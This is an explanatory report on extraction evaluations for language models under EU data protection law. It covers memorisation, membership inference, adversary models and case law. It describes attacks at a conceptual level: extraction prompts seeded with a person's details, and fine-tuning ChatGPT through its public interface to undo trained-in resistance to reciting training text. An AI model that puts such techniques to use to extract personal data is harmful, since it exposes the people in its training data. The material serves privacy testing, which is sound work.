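# Testing whether data can be extracted from an AI model: from the legal standard of reasonable likelihood to a measurable evaluation

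## What a model can keep of its training data, and why the law asks

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, which usually contain personal data such as names, addresses, medical histories and complaints to an energy company. After training, the model runs without the documents, but it may still hold parts of them that somebody could extract.

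In Europe that possibility has legal consequences. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, does not apply to anonymous models. A model is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain personal data from it by realistic means. The natural way to check this is an extraction evaluation, in which a defined attacker tries to get defined information out of the model within a defined budget. Regulators expect such tests in most cases but have not specified numerical criteria for them.

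### Weights, queries and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and sending a prompt and receiving an answer is one query.

The software can pick the next token in two ways. It can always take the most probable one, so the same prompt yields the same answer each time. Or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Under sampling, the probability that a passage from the training data appears is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*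 (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 90%. The whole passage then comes out about once in 200 tries. A model that often reproduces a long passage must therefore give nearly every token in it a probability close to 100%.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers set by training. Training runs through the documents, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A large model has billions of weights, and none of them stores a document the way a database row stores a record. A developer can publish the weights (a weights release), after which anyone can copy them and the release can't be undone. Or the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send prompts (a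 query service).

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a vast amount of general text, much of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer continues the training on a smaller, more specialised collection. Suppose an energy supplier fine-tunes a general model on old customer correspondence so that the model can draft replies. One letter contains this invented record: Jana Orlik, customer number 407719, 14 Millrace Lane, missed two payments in March.

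### Why most records fade and some remain

The model learns the usual greeting, paragraph order and tone of a payment reminder from thousands of letters. This is generalisation, which the supplier wanted, and it does not require the model to keep anything about Jana Orlik.

A model can also store only a limited amount of data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training small models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest models tested had 1.5 billion parameters, but if the figure holds for a model with 8 billion, that model could store roughly 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of this size whose training text took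 up about 7 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. Even allowing for compression, that model cannot have stored most of its training text. When the researchers trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised it until their capacity was full and then shifted towards learning general patterns.

An average like this offers little reassurance to any one person, because models store some texts far more completely than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that the researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy from its first few words.

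Researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some passages and not others, but several risk factors are known. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance for model providers from the French data protection authority, CNIL, lists these factors. Models tend to memorise rare or outlying records first, and also records that appear many times. The risk also rises when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data, or when the fine-tuning set contains personal data. Jana Orlik's record could meet several of these conditions. Her name is unusual, the fine-tuning set is small, and if her complaint led to a long email thread, every reply may have quoted the same lines.

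### Four terms, and one record

A model has **memorised** the Orlik record if training on it caused the model to assign an unusually high probability to those particular words. The information is then stored in the weights, although nobody could identify where.

**Extraction** means getting a model to output its training data. For example, an attacker types "Jana Orlik, customer number 407719, of" and the model continues with her address and the missed payments. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A model can have memorised a record that no known prompt can extract. Here, extraction also includes reading information directly from the weights, because European regulators count that too.

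A correct output is not always an extraction. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a chat model to repeat passages they put in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both kinds equally well, so the copying was not evidence of memorisation. An attacker who types in Orlik's address and gets it back has likewise learned nothing. A lucky guess is harder to tell from an extraction. "Missed two payments" may be a common phrase in reminder letters, and a model that never saw her record could produce it. Morris and colleagues conclude from examples like these that producing a text does not by itself prove memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues accept the difficulty but think a comparison solves it. The tester checks how probable the model makes similar texts it never saw, and counts an output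 only if the model makes it clearly more probable than those.

Fine-tuning also matters because attackers can use it to extract training data. Developers train chat models to behave as assistants, and as a side effect the models rarely recite training text in response to ordinary prompts. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr weakened this behaviour by fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface. The model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. If the energy supplier's model came with a similar fine-tuning interface, a test that used only ordinary prompts would miss this kind of attack.

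In **membership inference**, the attacker already has the Orlik record, or a good guess at it, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A simple method is to measure how well the model predicts the record and answer "yes" if the score is better than some cut-off. That answer alone can be harmful. If the supplier had fine-tuned only on letters to customers in arrears, learning that Orlik's letter was among them would reveal that she owed money. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives a similar example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease.

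Researchers often use membership inference as a proxy for privacy risk in general, but *Bits and Memories* (2026) argues that it is a poor one. The paper studies quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Earlier work had found that quantisation makes membership inference less successful, which suggested a gain in privacy. *Bits and Memories* measured verbatim extraction instead, and found that quantisation reduced extraction faster than it reduced the model's general ability, but not by enough to serve as a defence.

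It is also easy to read too much into a failure of membership inference. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for the method to work reliably on an average record. The Orlik record is not average, and by the same reasoning, members of a fine-tuning set of a few thousand letters should be much easier to identify.

**Differential privacy.** Suppose the supplier trains the model twice, once with the Orlik record and once without it. Training is differentially private if the two results are so alike that nobody who studies one of them could tell with much confidence which it was. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training, so that no single record can change the weights much. The limit on that confidence holds against every attack on the record, including attacks not yet invented.

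Adding more noise gives a stronger privacy guarantee but a less accurate model, and according to NIST, developers often settle for weak settings. A guarantee for one record is also weaker for a person who appears in forty records.

### The other meaning of "model extraction"

In security research, "model extraction" usually means copying the model itself rather than extracting its training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes attackers who query a deployed model many times and train a substitute on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying the abilities of its model Claude in this way, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

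The victim in such a case is the company that owns the model. In an extraction evaluation, the concern is for the people in the training data, and "extraction" here always means getting information about that data out of a model. The two attacks need different defences. Differential privacy, for example, protects the Orlik record but does not stop a competitor from cloning the supplier's model. However, NIST points out that an attacker who has obtained a model's weights can then mount stronger attacks that need them, including attacks on the training data.

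### What turns on anonymity

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information outside this definition is anonymous, and the regulation does not apply to it. The distinction is familiar for spreadsheets, but it was unclear how to apply it to a model's weights. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities agree on common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data.

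In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though it no longer looks like the original, and authorities have to judge each model on its own facts. The Board saw no need for a close inquiry when a model is built to supply personal data from its training set, for instance to imitate a particular person's voice. Such a model cannot be anonymous. The energy supplier's model belongs to the larger group that is harder to judge, because its purpose is to write letters and any disclosure about Jana Orlik would be accidental.

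If the supplier can show that its model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation. According to the EDPB, even if a developer used personal data unlawfully in training, that breach should not affect later use of the model once it has become anonymous. A developer with doubtful training data therefore has much to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. But the supplier still needed a lawful ground for using the letters in training, and the GDPR still applies to the personal data that customers later type into the system.

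If the model is not anonymous, those duties extend to the model itself. The supplier needs a legal basis under the GDPR for running it, such as a legitimate interest that is not outweighed by the interests of the people concerned. It must tell people, in terms they can understand, what happens to their data. It must also respect their rights, including the right to erasure where the conditions for it are met. Erasure is difficult because the model's weights contain no separate record of Jana Orlik that the supplier could delete, as it could delete her row from a database.

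CNIL says the duties also fall on others who distribute or use the model. It says a successful extraction may count as a data breach, which the provider may have to report within 72 hours. In serious cases, CNIL can require a provider to retrain or withdraw a model. The EDPB accepts that an authority may order a whole model to be erased if that is proportionate.

A provider that claims its model is anonymous bears the burden of proof. It has to document why extraction is unlikely enough to support the claim, and in most cases CNIL expects the documentation to include the results of attack tests. These tests are useful even when the claim fails. CNIL describes a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on medical reports and finds that simple queries can extract personal data from the public pre-training text. The hospital may stop testing there, but it must then assume that the medical reports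 are just as easy to extract. If it tries harder attacks, it can find out whether that is true and adjust its safeguards accordingly.

### Three values that the law leaves open

Under the legal standard, the chance of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Anyone testing the supplier's model against this standard must first choose three values, and neither the EDPB's opinion nor CNIL's guidance sets any of them.

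The answer depends partly on the attacker. A stranger with a chat window and Jana Orlik's name is in a very different position from a former partner who knows her address and customer number, or an engineer who holds the weights. NIST observes that extraction generally works better the more the attacker already knows. The answer may also depend on whose position the assessor takes. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB accepts that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The guidelines are still a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the Board invited comments until 30 October 2026.

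Another is the query budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker in the test may make and what they cost. Suppose a prompt brings out the Orlik record once in a thousand tries on average. An attacker who makes ten tries has about a 1% chance of extracting the record, while one who makes a thousand has about a 63% chance. A tester could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

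The last is the success threshold, which is how low the measured rate must be to count as insignificant. An average over all customers is not enough, because the EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for *any* person whose data went into the training. If the supplier has a million customers and its model discloses only Jana Orlik's record, but does so every time, the average rate is one in a million even though hers is 100%.

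## The legal test: reasonable means and insignificant likelihood

No article of the GDPR deals specifically with the training data an AI model retains. Anyone who claims that the energy supplier's model is anonymous has to rely on the GDPR's general definition of personal data, a paragraph in its preamble, and court judgments about website logs, a press release and a failed bank. The EDPB applied this law to AI models in its 2024 opinion, and its 2026 draft guidelines cover anonymisation in general.

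### The definition and Recital 26

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a human being, not a company, and that person is identified or identifiable. People are identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, for example by a name, a customer number, location data or some feature of their physical, economic or social identity. If either condition fails, the information is anonymous.

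Information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The EDPB's draft guidelines give the example of a car's service record, which describes a car but relates to the mechanic if somebody uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. The information about Jana Orlik's two missed payments clearly relates to her, because she is its subject.

Identifiability is harder. The EDPB considers people identified when they can be told apart from others in a given context, and so treated differently, even without a name. If only one person on a street both wears a black suit and walks a dog, those two details together identify that person, even though many others wear black suits or walk dogs. Similarly, a model that writes about a customer at 14 Millrace Lane who missed two payments in March may identify Orlik without naming her.

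Recital 26 sets out how to decide whether a person is identifiable. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles. They are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) The assessor must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, here the energy supplier. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available today and how it is developing.

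The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had a very similar recital, and the earliest of the three leading judgments interprets that recital. The two later judgments concern Regulation 2018/1725, which sets data protection rules for the EU's own institutions. Its definition and recital match the GDPR's, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets all three laws in the same way.

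### Reasonable means, defined by what rules them out

Patrick Breyer visited websites run by German federal institutions. The sites logged the time of each visit, the page and the visitor's IP address, among other details. An IP address is a number that identifies a computer on the internet. Breyer's was dynamic, so his internet provider assigned a new one for each connection, and only the provider could match it to a customer. He asked the German courts to stop the state from storing his address.

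In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the German federal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union which of two academic views to follow on whether a website visitor's IP address is personal data. Under the "objective" view, the address is personal data for everyone if anyone can identify the visitor. Under the "relative" view, it is personal data for the internet provider, but not for a website operator who could identify the visitor only with disproportionate effort.

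The Court assessed whether the visitor was identifiable from the operator's position. According to its press release, *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest* (2016), the address is personal data for the operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's information. Someone else can therefore hold the missing information, as long as there is a realistic way to get it.

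*Breyer* also set the limit that later judgments repeat. A means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits identifying the person, or if doing so is impossible in practice because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. In either case, the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

The Court of Justice applied this limit in *OC v Commission* (2024). The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had issued a press release about suspected fraud involving a research grant of around €1.1 million. The release did not name the scientist, but it described her as a young Greek woman whose father worked at the university hosting the project, and it identified the agency that had paid the grant. A German journalist worked out who she was and published her name. The General Court, the EU's lower court, held that she was not identifiable, because an average reader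 could not have identified her and the journalist was a science specialist who already knew about her.

The Court of Justice disagreed. People in her field could recognise her without much trouble, and strangers could identify her by reading the descriptions of about 70 projects hosted in Greece on the funding agency's website and combining them with other internet searches. The Court did not think this effort disproportionate, partly because an allegation of fraud makes readers, especially journalists, want to know more. The case went back to the General Court, which ordered compensation, according to eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*.

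Two of the Court's points about evidence in *OC* also apply to AI models. First, the scientist did not have to prove that any of her colleagues had actually identified her, because the law requires only that a person be identifiable. So the energy supplier could not defend its model by pointing out that nobody has yet complained of an extraction. Second, the journalist's success did not settle the matter by itself. The Court still examined whether people could identify the scientist by reasonable means. If one researcher with unusual knowledge of Orlik gets her record out of the model, that is a strong reason to look at how they did it, and the legal conclusion depends on the method they used.

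The legal test does not specify which attacks a tester has to run. The EDPB notes in the draft guidelines that the Court has defined reasonable means only by what rules them out: impossibility, disproportionate effort and legal prohibition. A known extraction attack therefore stays in the assessment until the supplier can show that one of these grounds rules it out.

**Impossibility** is the simplest of the three. An attack that needs the model's weights is impossible for someone who cannot get them.

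Disproportionate effort is a weaker defence than it may sound, because most documented techniques for re-identifying people need few resources and run on ordinary hardware, according to the EDPB. Some techniques for aggregate data need more computing power, but attackers can rent it fairly cheaply. Collecting additional information about the target often costs more, though the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce that cost, at least where the sources are public. These remarks are about anonymised data in general, so the supplier would have to measure the cost of an attack on a particular model.

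**Legal prohibition** works only against people whom the law restrains. The EDPB starts by assuming that people obey the law, but evidence of a concrete risk can rebut this assumption, for example if nobody enforces the prohibition, if the gains from breaking it exceed the risks, if the data are badly protected, or if others have broken it in comparable situations. In one EDPB example, a media company shares anonymised information with a public authority but keeps the originals on servers with outdated security. The information is anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for foreign hackers who could intercept it and break into the servers. By the same reasoning, the energy supplier could not ignore an attack on poorly protected weights just because hacking is a crime.

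A contract does not count as a legal prohibition. Terms of use that forbid customers to extract training data may add some protection to technical safeguards, but the parties can change or ignore them. The EDPB is also wary of the argument that nobody would bother to try, because motives are hard to prove and they change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. An assessor can, however, consider how much the data would be worth to an attacker, since a large gain can make a costly attack worthwhile.

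### Anonymous for whom

*Breyer* did not fully settle whose means count, and the Court of Justice returned to the question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU authority that winds up failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and labelled each comment with a random 33-digit code. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte but kept the information that linked codes to people. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation, because the data still relate to individuals but only the holder of that information can tell which ones.

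The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for Deloitte too, simply because a key existed. The Court rejected that argument. It held that the comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other sources. The Court did not have to decide whether Deloitte could do this, because the case concerned the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data, and the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025), a case note, interprets the judgment as confirming the relative view.

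Suppose the supplier's model outputs "customer 407719 missed two payments" and nothing else. The supplier can look up the number in its billing system, so for the supplier this is information about Jana Orlik. A stranger who has only the number may be unable to identify her. On the relative view, the same sentence can therefore be personal data for the supplier and anonymous for the stranger.

This does not let the supplier give the model to anyone it likes. Under the Court's case law, data that are impersonal in themselves can become personal, for the recipients and indirectly for the holder, when the holder makes them available to people who have reasonable means of identification. If the data are later transferred to third parties, they count as personal when it cannot be ruled out that the third parties have such means. A model with published weights is therefore much harder to call anonymous,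 because the developer does not know who will download the weights or what they already know. One of them may be Orlik's former partner. With a query service, users receive only the answers, and the supplier may know who the users are.

In its draft guidelines, the EDPB builds on this by first asking for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. The assessor usually judges anonymity from the position of each such person or organisation, called a relevant entity. Contractors are an exception. If an online shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the shop's behalf, and the shop can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. Without this exception, a controller could escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work. A cloud company that runs the energy supplier's model under the supplier's instructions would be in the same position as the agency. However,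 a research institute that receives hospital data and decides for itself what to do with them is a separate entity with its own means.

The assessor can leave out people who have no access to the data and no realistic prospect of getting it. But relevant entities may include people who were never supposed to have the data, such as rogue employees and cybercriminals.

### Two likelihoods for an AI model

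The EDPB's 2024 opinion, which predates the SRB judgment by nine months, splits the general test into two conditions for a model trained on personal data. The likelihood that somebody directly extracts personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data was used in training, given all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

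Direct extraction means working on the model itself, with little or no use of the users' prompt interface, as someone with a copy of the supplier's weights could do. The other likelihood is that someone obtains personal data from the model's answers, intentionally or not. If a clerk asks for a routine payment reminder and the model fills in Orlik's address, memorized from its training data, the clerk has obtained her data from a query.

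Suppose the supplier adds a filter that removes street addresses from every answer. The EDPB observes that such measures may make queries less likely to reveal personal data but may not affect the likelihood of direct extraction. It also wants the assessment to consider direct access to the model, so the supplier would have to show separately that nobody is likely to obtain the weights, or that the weights would reveal very little.

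The opinion is not quite consistent about how strict the test is. In one passage, the EDPB tells authorities to look for evidence that personal data "cannot" be extracted by reasonable means and that "any output" of the model does not relate to the people in the training data. Taken literally, this wording would fail a model for a single accidental disclosure. A few paragraphs later, the EDPB requires only that the likelihood of obtaining personal data be insignificant. The second version is closer to the case law, and the draft guidelines confirm that the likelihood need not be zero. The opinion does not set a numerical threshold.

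The EDPB accepts that not every model needs the same amount of testing. A public model may face an unknown number of people using an unknown range of methods, while a model that only a company's employees can use faces fewer people. The EDPB says authorities may therefore consider different levels of testing and of resistance to attack. So a supplier that keeps its model in-house can argue for a smaller test than a developer who publishes the weights. But the assessment must also cover unintended reuse or disclosure, and the EDPB's opinion does not specify how much smaller the test may be.

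The opinion treats a model as either anonymous or not, which fits awkwardly with the relative view. After the SRB judgment, it seems more accurate to say that a model is anonymous for particular people with a particular kind of access to it, and the draft guidelines move in that direction.

### The draft guidelines: factors, approaches and criteria

On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft Guidelines 02/2026 for consultation. They are meant to update a 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques, and details may change before the EDPB adopts a final version.

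The draft lists five kinds of objective factor that bear on whether someone is likely to use a given means. They are nearly the same as those in the 2024 opinion, and for the supplier's model they might come out like this:

- The properties of the data: how unusual Orlik's record is, how precise it is, and whether it survives only as part of an average. For AI models, the opinion adds the properties of the model and of the training procedure.
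- The context of release: who can reach the model, and whether the restrictions on access are effective and permanent.
- Additional information that would help to identify her, and how likely it is that someone can get it.
- The time and money needed to get that information.
- The technology available now, together with developments that one can reasonably foresee.

An assessor can use these factors in two ways. The first, which the EDPB calls the contextual approach, is to examine each relevant entity separately and ask what it could do with its own access, knowledge and resources. This follows the legal standard most closely, but it is easy to get wrong, because an assessor who does not know about one entity's additional information may declare data anonymous when they are not.

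In the simplified approach, the assessor ignores the differences between entities. For a model, this would mean testing against one imaginary attacker who combines the best access, the most knowledge and the largest resources that any real attacker might have. If this attacker extracts nothing, the supplier can stop. If the attacker succeeds, the supplier can treat the model as personal data, which may be more cautious than the law requires, or check whether any real person could have done the same. The EDPB suggests that combining the approaches in this way may often help.

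The simplified approach makes things easier for the organisation doing the anonymising but does not change the legal standard. The EDPB says that outsiders cannot use it to prove that data are personal. If a critic shows that an attacker with every conceivable advantage can extract Orlik's record, the supplier may still answer that no such attacker exists. The supplier would need good evidence for this. The EDPB also recommends safety margins for anyone who relies on the contextual approach, since an entity's capabilities can grow after a data leak or with time.

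Under both approaches, the assessor applies three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that belongs to a single person.
- No Linkage: people cannot connect the data with information about the same person from another source.
- No Inference: people cannot draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If the data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the assessor has to find out whether the failure makes somebody identifiable.

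The criteria suit tables better than they suit models. The EDPB noted in its 2024 opinion that a model usually contains no records that anyone could isolate or link directly. It contains parameters that represent relationships between the data, and the risk is that someone infers personal data from them. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB treats extraction from a supposedly anonymous model as an advanced form of inference, and gives the example of prompting a model with what one already knows about a person.

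For a model, the test depends mostly on what counts as a "specific" and "meaningful" inference. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if its use could affect that person's rights or interests, and if it depends on the data under assessment and not on general knowledge. The EDPB gives the example of the statement that green is a popular colour. Somebody may conclude from it that Connor likes green, which is information about Connor, but the statement itself contains nothing about him. Similarly, the supplier's model may have learned that customers who receive a second reminder have usually missed two payments. If somebody uses the model to guess that a customer missed two payments, and that customer's letters were never in the training set, the guess comes from a general pattern. But if the model outputs this about Orlik because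 it memorised her letter, the inference comes from her data. One way to tell these cases apart is to compare what people can infer with and without her record in the training set.

Membership inference can count as well. The EDPB's example is a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, from which someone works out that Alex is a member.

The draft guidelines repeat that anonymity must hold for every individual. Protection does not have to be equally strong for everyone, but the likelihood of re-identification has to be insignificant for each person. This is because the EDPB treats a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal records as entirely personal data, unless the organisation handles the two parts separately. That is a particular problem for AI models. The energy supplier cannot separate Orlik's letter from the rest of the weights, so if the model discloses only her record,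 the GDPR applies to the whole model.

Attack techniques improve and more additional information becomes available over time. If the likelihood of identification is then no longer insignificant, anonymous data become personal again. The EDPB recommends reassessing that likelihood from time to time. If the result is bad, a supplier that runs a query service can change or withdraw the model, but a developer who has published the weights can do little.

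### The Hamburg position

The data protection commissioner in Hamburg, Germany, thinks most of this analysis is unnecessary for language models. The commissioner's *Discussion Paper: Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published in July 2024, argues that these models store no personal data. On this view, merely keeping a language model on a server is not processing of personal data. People can exercise their rights over the inputs and outputs of the system built around the model, but they have no right to have the model itself corrected or erased. If a developer breaks the law in training a model, that does not make it unlawful for someone else to use it.

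The argument starts from what a model contains after training, which is a set of mathematical relationships between tokens. Nobody can learn anything about Jana Orlik from a fragment of the name "Orlik", and the model has no entry that lists her name, address and payment history together.

The Hamburg authority then compares language models with what the Court of Justice has recognised as personal data. An IP address means nothing to most people, but it points to a particular connection and, with the right additional information, to a particular customer. The authority sees nothing in a language model that points to a particular person in this way. It accepts that researchers have extracted training data from models but doubts that this proves the data is stored there, since a model can produce a true statement about someone by chance. It adds that some attacks may take so much effort, or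 be so clearly unlawful, that they are not reasonable means.

The EDPB's opinion came five months later. It does not mention Hamburg by name, but it rejects Hamburg's central premise. Information can relate to a person even if its technical form hides the connection, as when only a machine can read it. The EDPB thinks this is particularly true of AI models, because someone may be able to recover personal data from the statistical relationships in their parameters or by querying them. If people can obtain information about individuals in the training set by reasonable means, the model is not anonymous. But the EDPB did not declare that every model trained on personal data is itself personal data.

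The two authorities disagree about whether it matters how a model holds information, or only whether somebody can extract it. The EDPB has the stronger argument. Like a model, a compressed file contains no readable names, but nobody would call it anonymous for that reason. Researchers recovered a nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, which shows that relationships between tokens can preserve a very long text in the right order. They can therefore also preserve a four-line customer record.

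Hamburg's doubts about attacks are more persuasive. A correct answer can be a lucky guess, and an attack can be too laborious to count as a reasonable means. But whether either is true may depend on the particular model and attack, so anyone who relies on these doubts needs the same evidence that the EDPB requires. The doubts therefore do not support a general rule that language models contain no personal data.

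### The Digital Omnibus

The definition of personal data in Article 4(1) may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would write the relative view into this definition. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can.

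Up to this point the proposal resembles the SRB judgment, but it goes further on what happens when data are passed to someone else. Under the Commission's text, information would not become personal data for its present holder merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone, whereas under the Court's case law, data can become personal for the holder too if they are made available to people who have reasonable means of identification. This could matter considerably to a developer who publishes a model's weights after deleting the training data. Today that developer has to consider what the people who download the weights could extract, but under the proposed definition it could argue that only its own means matter.

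The Council, which represents the member states' governments, decided in October 2026 to keep the present definition. The amendment cannot become law unless the Council and the European Parliament agree on a common text, and negotiations on the package have continued since. For now, a developer who publishes weights must still take the recipients' means into account.

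## Who the tested attacker should be

The law supplies many candidates for the attacker in an extraction evaluation, such as journalists, neighbours and hackers, but a tester can't run a test against "a neighbour" without first stating what that neighbour can do. This statement is the adversary model, and it has four parameters:

- Access: what the attacker can do with the model, from typing prompts into a chat window to copying the weights.
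- Side information: what the attacker already knows about the target, such as Jana Orlik's address or customer number.
- Skill: the techniques the attacker can carry out.
- Resources: time, money, computing power and user accounts.

The EDPB's objective factors cover most of what defines the attacker. The context in which the model is released determines the attacker's access, and two of the factors concern additional information and the cost of obtaining it. No factor addresses skill directly, but the factor on available technology covers it indirectly.

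Regulators expect developers to do this work themselves. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB tells authorities to consider whether a developer has assessed the risk from different types of people, including outsiders who gain unintended access to the model. Ideally, the developer also documents the threat model (much the same as an adversary model) behind its safeguards. In a checklist, CNIL (2026) tells developers to establish whether they need to run re-identification attacks on the model and how thorough these should be.

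### From a list of people to an adversary model

The GDPR sets no conditions on who might do the identifying, so the EDPB's draft guidelines list many possible entities. Most of these entities are dangerous because they are strong on one or two parameters.

The controller, the organisations that receive the data and rogue employees all have access. Partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours often have little access but a lot of side information. Investigative journalists have skill, and they matter most when the data concern people who are in the public eye or soon will be. Domestic police and intelligence agencies have money, computing power, experts and legal powers to gather data. Foreign intelligence agencies have similar resources and may not be bound by the same laws. Unethical companies may hold large datasets and exploit legal loopholes to get more. Cybercriminals break the law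 to gain access.

The EDPB does not require every assessment to cover all of them. Which ones matter depends on who receives the data, directly or indirectly. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses under strong security. Out of caution, the institute assumes that the table might still leak over the years, and lists who could then have it: its own authorised staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone who gets the table from one of these. To find a patient's diagnosis, these people would have to know the patient's sex, year of birth and rough postcode, and that the patient is in the table. Close relatives may know all this, but the institute leaves them out because it considers it extremely unlikely that a leaked copy would reach them.

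The energy supplier can reason the same way, but the answer depends on how it uses the model. If only twenty clerks can query the model, the supplier probably doesn't need to test for an attacker like Orlik's former partner, unless he is one of the clerks or knows one well. If the supplier puts the model behind a chat window for all its customers, the former partner has both access and side information.

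The example is hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, where the EDPB says that under appropriate security controls, access is a reasonably likely means only for authorised users. The institute in the example has state-of-the-art security, yet it still counts hackers as possible attackers. The final version may resolve this. Until then, a supplier that keeps its weights on a secure server would be wise to test against at least one attacker who has stolen them.

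### What an attacker can hire, and what a ban removes

Attackers can also draw on other people's skills. In another of the EDPB's examples, a controller wants to share data with a business partner and finds that a technique would re-identify people. The partner could not carry out the technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so it still counts as a means the partner is reasonably likely to use.

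This makes an attacker's lack of skill a weak reason for leaving an attack out of the test. Orlik's former partner may know nothing about language models, but if a freelancer would do the work for a fee the partner can afford, the attack depends on resources rather than skill. The EDPB calls such a combination a chain of means and asks how likely the whole chain is to come together. The tester should not simply multiply the probabilities of the links. Three links with a one-in-ten chance each would all come together once in a thousand cases if they were independent, but they are not independent when one determined person is arranging all three.

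The EDPB warns about arguments from lack of motivation, partly because identification can happen through accident or negligence, or because outside circumstances force somebody into it. This warning applies to the supplier, who may object that nobody would go to this trouble over a gas bill. At least one tested attacker should therefore have no motive. This could be the clerk who asks for a routine payment reminder and gets Orlik's address.

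The tester can take into account the data's value to the attacker, which need not be monetary and is different from sensitivity. The EDPB's example is a person's hobby, which may be harmless information but still worth money to an advertiser. Orlik's missed payments could interest a landlord or a debt collector. The tester can also consider the risks the attacker would run. Motivation does not need its own parameter, because it helps determine how much time and money the attacker would plausibly spend.

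A legal prohibition only limits attackers whom the law restrains, so the tester has to apply it to each attacker separately. A ban on hacking can justify assuming that a public authority won't use stolen weights, but a criminal abroad still might. The law can also add to an attacker's means. If it gives someone a way to get additional information, as in *Breyer*, the EDPB treats that means as reasonably likely to be used.

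Contracts restrict an attacker less than technical controls do, and the EDPB wants any contractual safeguards to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. Suppose the supplier's terms of use forbid users to send more than a hundred prompts a day. An attacker can ignore that term, so the test should not assume the limit will be followed. If the supplier's software enforces the limit by refusing further prompts, the test can include it, because it restricts the attacker's access.

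### The motivated intruder

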